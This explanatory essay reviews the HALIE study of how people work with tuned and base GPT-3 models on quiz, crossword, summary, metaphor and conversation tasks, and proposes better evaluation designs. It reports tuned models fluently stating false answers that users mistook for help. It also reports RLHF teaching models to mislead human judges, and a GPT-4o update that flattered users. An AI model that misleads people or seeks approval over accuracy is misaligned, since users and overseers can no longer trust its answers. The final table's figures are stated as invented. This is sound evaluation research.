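Benchmarks leave out the user, who can rephrase a question or ignore a bad answer. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) measured what people achieved with a model's help. Its framework, HALIE, records the whole session, including each request and edit, and combines the user's opinion with outside measures of the result. The study collected 1,015 sessions on five tasks.

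The study used four models. Two were base models, OpenAI's Davinci (the 175B GPT-3) and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. The other two, text-davinci-001 and text-babbage-001, were tuned models that OpenAI sold through its API.

#### Which tuned models were these?

text-babbage-001 appears to be about the same size as the 1.3B InstructGPT from the paper, but that does not show they are the same model. The size is an outside estimate, though a convincing one. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, tested the base version of Babbage and found scores very close to those published for the 1.3B GPT-3. On HellaSwag, for example, Babbage scored 54.5% and the 1.3B GPT-3 scored 54.7%, while the next size up, with 2.7B parameters, scored 62.8%.

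OpenAI's later index of models for researchers lists text-davinci-001 and text-babbage-001 as products of supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Labelers' preferences influenced these models through the choice of examples to imitate, without the PPO stage, so HALIE provides evidence about instruction tuning in general but only indirect evidence about RLHF.

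#### The small tuned model against the large base model

The table compares text-babbage-001 with Davinci, the closest match to the famous 2022 comparison. In each cell, the small tuned model's result comes first.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Performance | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | None | Correct answers: 52%, 48% | Helpfulness: 3.84, 3.52 |
| Crossword | None | Correct letters: 47%, 55% | Helpfulness: 2.27, 1.92 |
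| Summarizing news | One, then the user's own edited summaries | Consistent with the article: 89%, 57% | Helpfulness: 3.40, 3.80 |
| Writing metaphors | Three | Outside raters' overall score: 78%, 88% | Helpfulness: 3.64, 4.17 |
| Social conversation | Several | Sensible replies, as users judged them: 84%, 89% | Willingness to talk again: 3.35, 3.80 |

Users rated the small tuned model higher on the two tasks where the system passed their words to the model unchanged, and the large base model higher on the three where the system added worked examples. We would expect this pattern if much of a tuned model's advantage comes from handling requests that come without examples, and it agrees with the effect of the few-shot prefix in 2022.

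The pattern is only suggestive, because the five tasks differ in many other ways and several of the measured differences are small. The quiz result of 52% against 48% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and none of the differences in the metaphor task were statistically significant. For summaries and metaphors, the system also cut off text that ran past the answer, so the examples may not fully explain why Davinci did better.

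Outside measures disagreed with the users in two of the five rows, the crossword and summarization. In summarization, third-party raters judged the small tuned model's summaries the most consistent and relevant of the four models', but the users who edited the summaries found Davinci's more helpful and changed fewer words in them. The small model's summaries copied much longer stretches of the article, which makes a summary accurate but doesn't make it a good draft. It would be hard to say here that the outside raters were right and the users wrong.

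#### Tuning at the same size

Comparing text-davinci-001 with Davinci is a fairer test of the tuning claim, assuming they differ only in their training. In the quiz, 342 crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and chemistry, with help from one of the models on half of the questions. They answered 69% correctly with text-davinci-001 and 48% with Davinci. They also needed fewer requests per question with text-davinci-001 (1.78 against 2.66) and less time (1.36 minutes against 2.09).

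This 21-point gap has a margin of about ±7 points and is based on scores from an answer key, so it is strong evidence that tuning can help people get things right, not just make the answers more pleasant to read. However, Davinci received no few-shot prefix, so the gap applies to people who type requests directly into a base model.

Those people did learn to write better prompts. A Davinci user found that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking what causes cancer. Stanford CRFM, a research center that supported the study, describes users of both base models switching to unfinished sentences and short keywords, while users of the tuned models added details such as the possible answers. Everyone worked from the same pool of questions, so the difference in wording came largely from the model. Customer records from 2022 could not establish this.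 After a few questions of practice, Davinci's users still did worse than those of text-davinci-001.

A model's accuracy when answering alone did not always predict how well its users did. On the nutrition questions, text-babbage-001 had the lowest accuracy of the four models when it answered alone, but its users tied for the highest. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone, but people did better with Jumbo, which had done worst alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can supply useful information without being able to answer the question. With six questions per subject, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

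### The crossword result

The crossword experiment is HALIE's clearest evidence that people can overestimate a tuned model's help. Lee and colleagues divided 350 crowdworkers among the four models and five puzzles. Each worker spent about half an hour on a puzzle with a chat window open to one model, then rated how helpful the model had been in solving it, setting aside its fluency.

| Model | Helpfulness out of 5 | Enjoyment out of 5 | Correct letters |
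|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 3.14 | 2.91 | 63% |
| text-babbage-001 | 2.27 | 2.19 | 47% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 1.92 | 55% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 1.66 | 56% |

People rated text-davinci-001 as significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but their letter accuracy was significantly higher with it on only one. On another puzzle, taken from the *New York Times*, people using either tuned model did worse than people using the base models. The small tuned model ranked second for helpfulness and enjoyment but last for accuracy.

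These results show that ratings exaggerated the difference between models. Someone choosing by helpfulness would have ranked text-babbage-001 above Davinci, but the completed puzzles don't support that ranking. The results also don't show that tuning made people worse at crosswords, since the large tuned model had the highest accuracy overall and the 8-point difference between text-babbage-001 and Davinci is within its margin of about ±9.

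Lee and colleagues suspect that the tuned models stated false information fluently and confidently, and that people mistook it for help. When a user asked who won the 2018 World Cup, text-babbage-001 answered "The United States". Stanford CRFM describes a clue whose answer was "strudel". Tuned models fluently suggested wrong answers, such as Kirschwasser, which they called a type of pastry although it is a cherry brandy. Jumbo's text was repetitive and partly incoherent, but it led one user to the right word.

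The mismatch may have other causes. Each person used only one model, so they couldn't know how they would have done with another. Ease of use may also have affected the ratings, even though the question asked about solving the puzzle. People solving a crossword can catch some wrong words because they often conflict with letters already on the grid, but a customer who asks for a product description has no such check.

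### When approval becomes the training target

HALIE's tuned models learned from outputs that labelers rated highly. RLHF trains models further toward such outputs, so it could also strengthen any feature that makes a wrong answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing models before and after RLHF. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems.

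RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers 24.1% more often on the reading questions and 18.3% more often on the programs. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can hide errors even without such training, but here the training itself made errors harder to catch. The judges worked under time limits on difficult material, so the effect should be smaller where errors are easy to see. Most of the customer prompts in 2022 were short and asked for text rather than a checkable answer, and we don't know how much of InstructGPT's lead could have come from this effect.

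Users' approval can mislead a developer as well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes this weakened the influence of the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

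Before the release, offline tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It began to withdraw the update within days.

This case is a problem for the delivery claim, which otherwise needs the least evidence. Real users judged answers to their own requests, yet their preferences were still a bad guide to which model OpenAI should offer. A person may like an agreeable answer at the time and later regret acting on it. The case is not direct evidence about InstructGPT, whose labelers had instructions to value truthfulness, but it shows that preferences would still need a separate check even if customers replaced labelers.

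### Tasks that suit base models

The checks so far have mostly tested whether a tuned model is as good as it looks. Tuning also makes a model worse at some tasks, and an average over customers' requests can hide these losses.

The models differed in the variety of their replies, for example. Lee and colleagues sampled five replies from each large OpenAI model to the remark "I have a cat." All five from the tuned model, text-davinci-001, asked for the cat's name. The base model, Davinci, asked what kind of cat it was and invited the user to say more, but it also replied "This sentence is false." Users judged 92% of Davinci's replies to be specific to what they had said, compared with 83% for text-davinci-001. They rated the tuned model higher on most other qualities, but were about equally inclined to keep talking to either.

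A preference test that shows one output per prompt cannot detect this repetition. Asking for the cat's name is a good reply, and it might win every comparison. The repetition is a problem only for someone who wants several ideas or talks to the model often. Variety probably mattered to the customers in 2022 who wanted help with brainstorming.

West and Potts (2025) studied such tasks in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for a random number, tuned models tended to choose 7. Some also became almost fully predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. In creative writing, tuned models favored pleasantness over originality. Base models did better at all of these tasks. West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on their tasks, so a standard benchmark would not have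 revealed the loss.

The metaphor-writing results in HALIE also favor the base model. People working with Davinci accepted 71% of its suggestions, compared with 51% for text-davinci-001, and outside raters gave the sentences written with Davinci the highest scores. Only 32 people took part and the ratings did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence on its own. These tasks show that a win rate on mixed requests can't be treated as a ranking for every use. But they were chosen or designed to reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, so they don't imply that base models are better for writing in general.

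### Measuring both on the same outputs

In 2022, the benchmarks and the preference test used different prompts, so we can't tell whether labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs when those outputs were wrong. A better design would include prompts with checkable answers in the preference test. Researchers would score each output for correctness without showing the judges the scores, then group the comparisons by which output was right. The figures below are invented.

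| Correct output | Comparisons | Tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 60 | 41 |
| Tuned model's only | 20 | 18 |
| Base model's only | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

The tuned and base models are equally accurate, but the tuned model wins 71% of these comparisons, the same rate as InstructGPT against GPT-3 with the prefix. Judges chose the correct output in 18 of 20 cases when it came from the tuned model, but in only 8 of 20 when it came from the base model. If they had chosen the base model's correct outputs in 18 of 20 cases too, the tuned model would have won 61%, so the other ten points come from judges preferring its wrong answers.

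In the 60 comparisons in the first row, judges could not use correctness to choose between the answers, and they preferred the tuned model in about two thirds of them. Their preference may reflect clearer explanations, which are a real benefit, or length and tone, which may not be.

Many requests have no answer key. For these, researchers can give people a job to finish and measure the finished work, as Lee and colleagues did with summaries and metaphors. Outside experts should judge the work without knowing which model helped, and the researchers should record the time taken and the number of requests made to the model. One group should do the job without a model. In the HALIE quiz, each person answered half the questions alone, so the researchers could measure whether a model helped as well as which model helped more. People should rate the model before they learn how well they did, then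 again afterward. A drop in the rating would measure how far their first impression had misled them.
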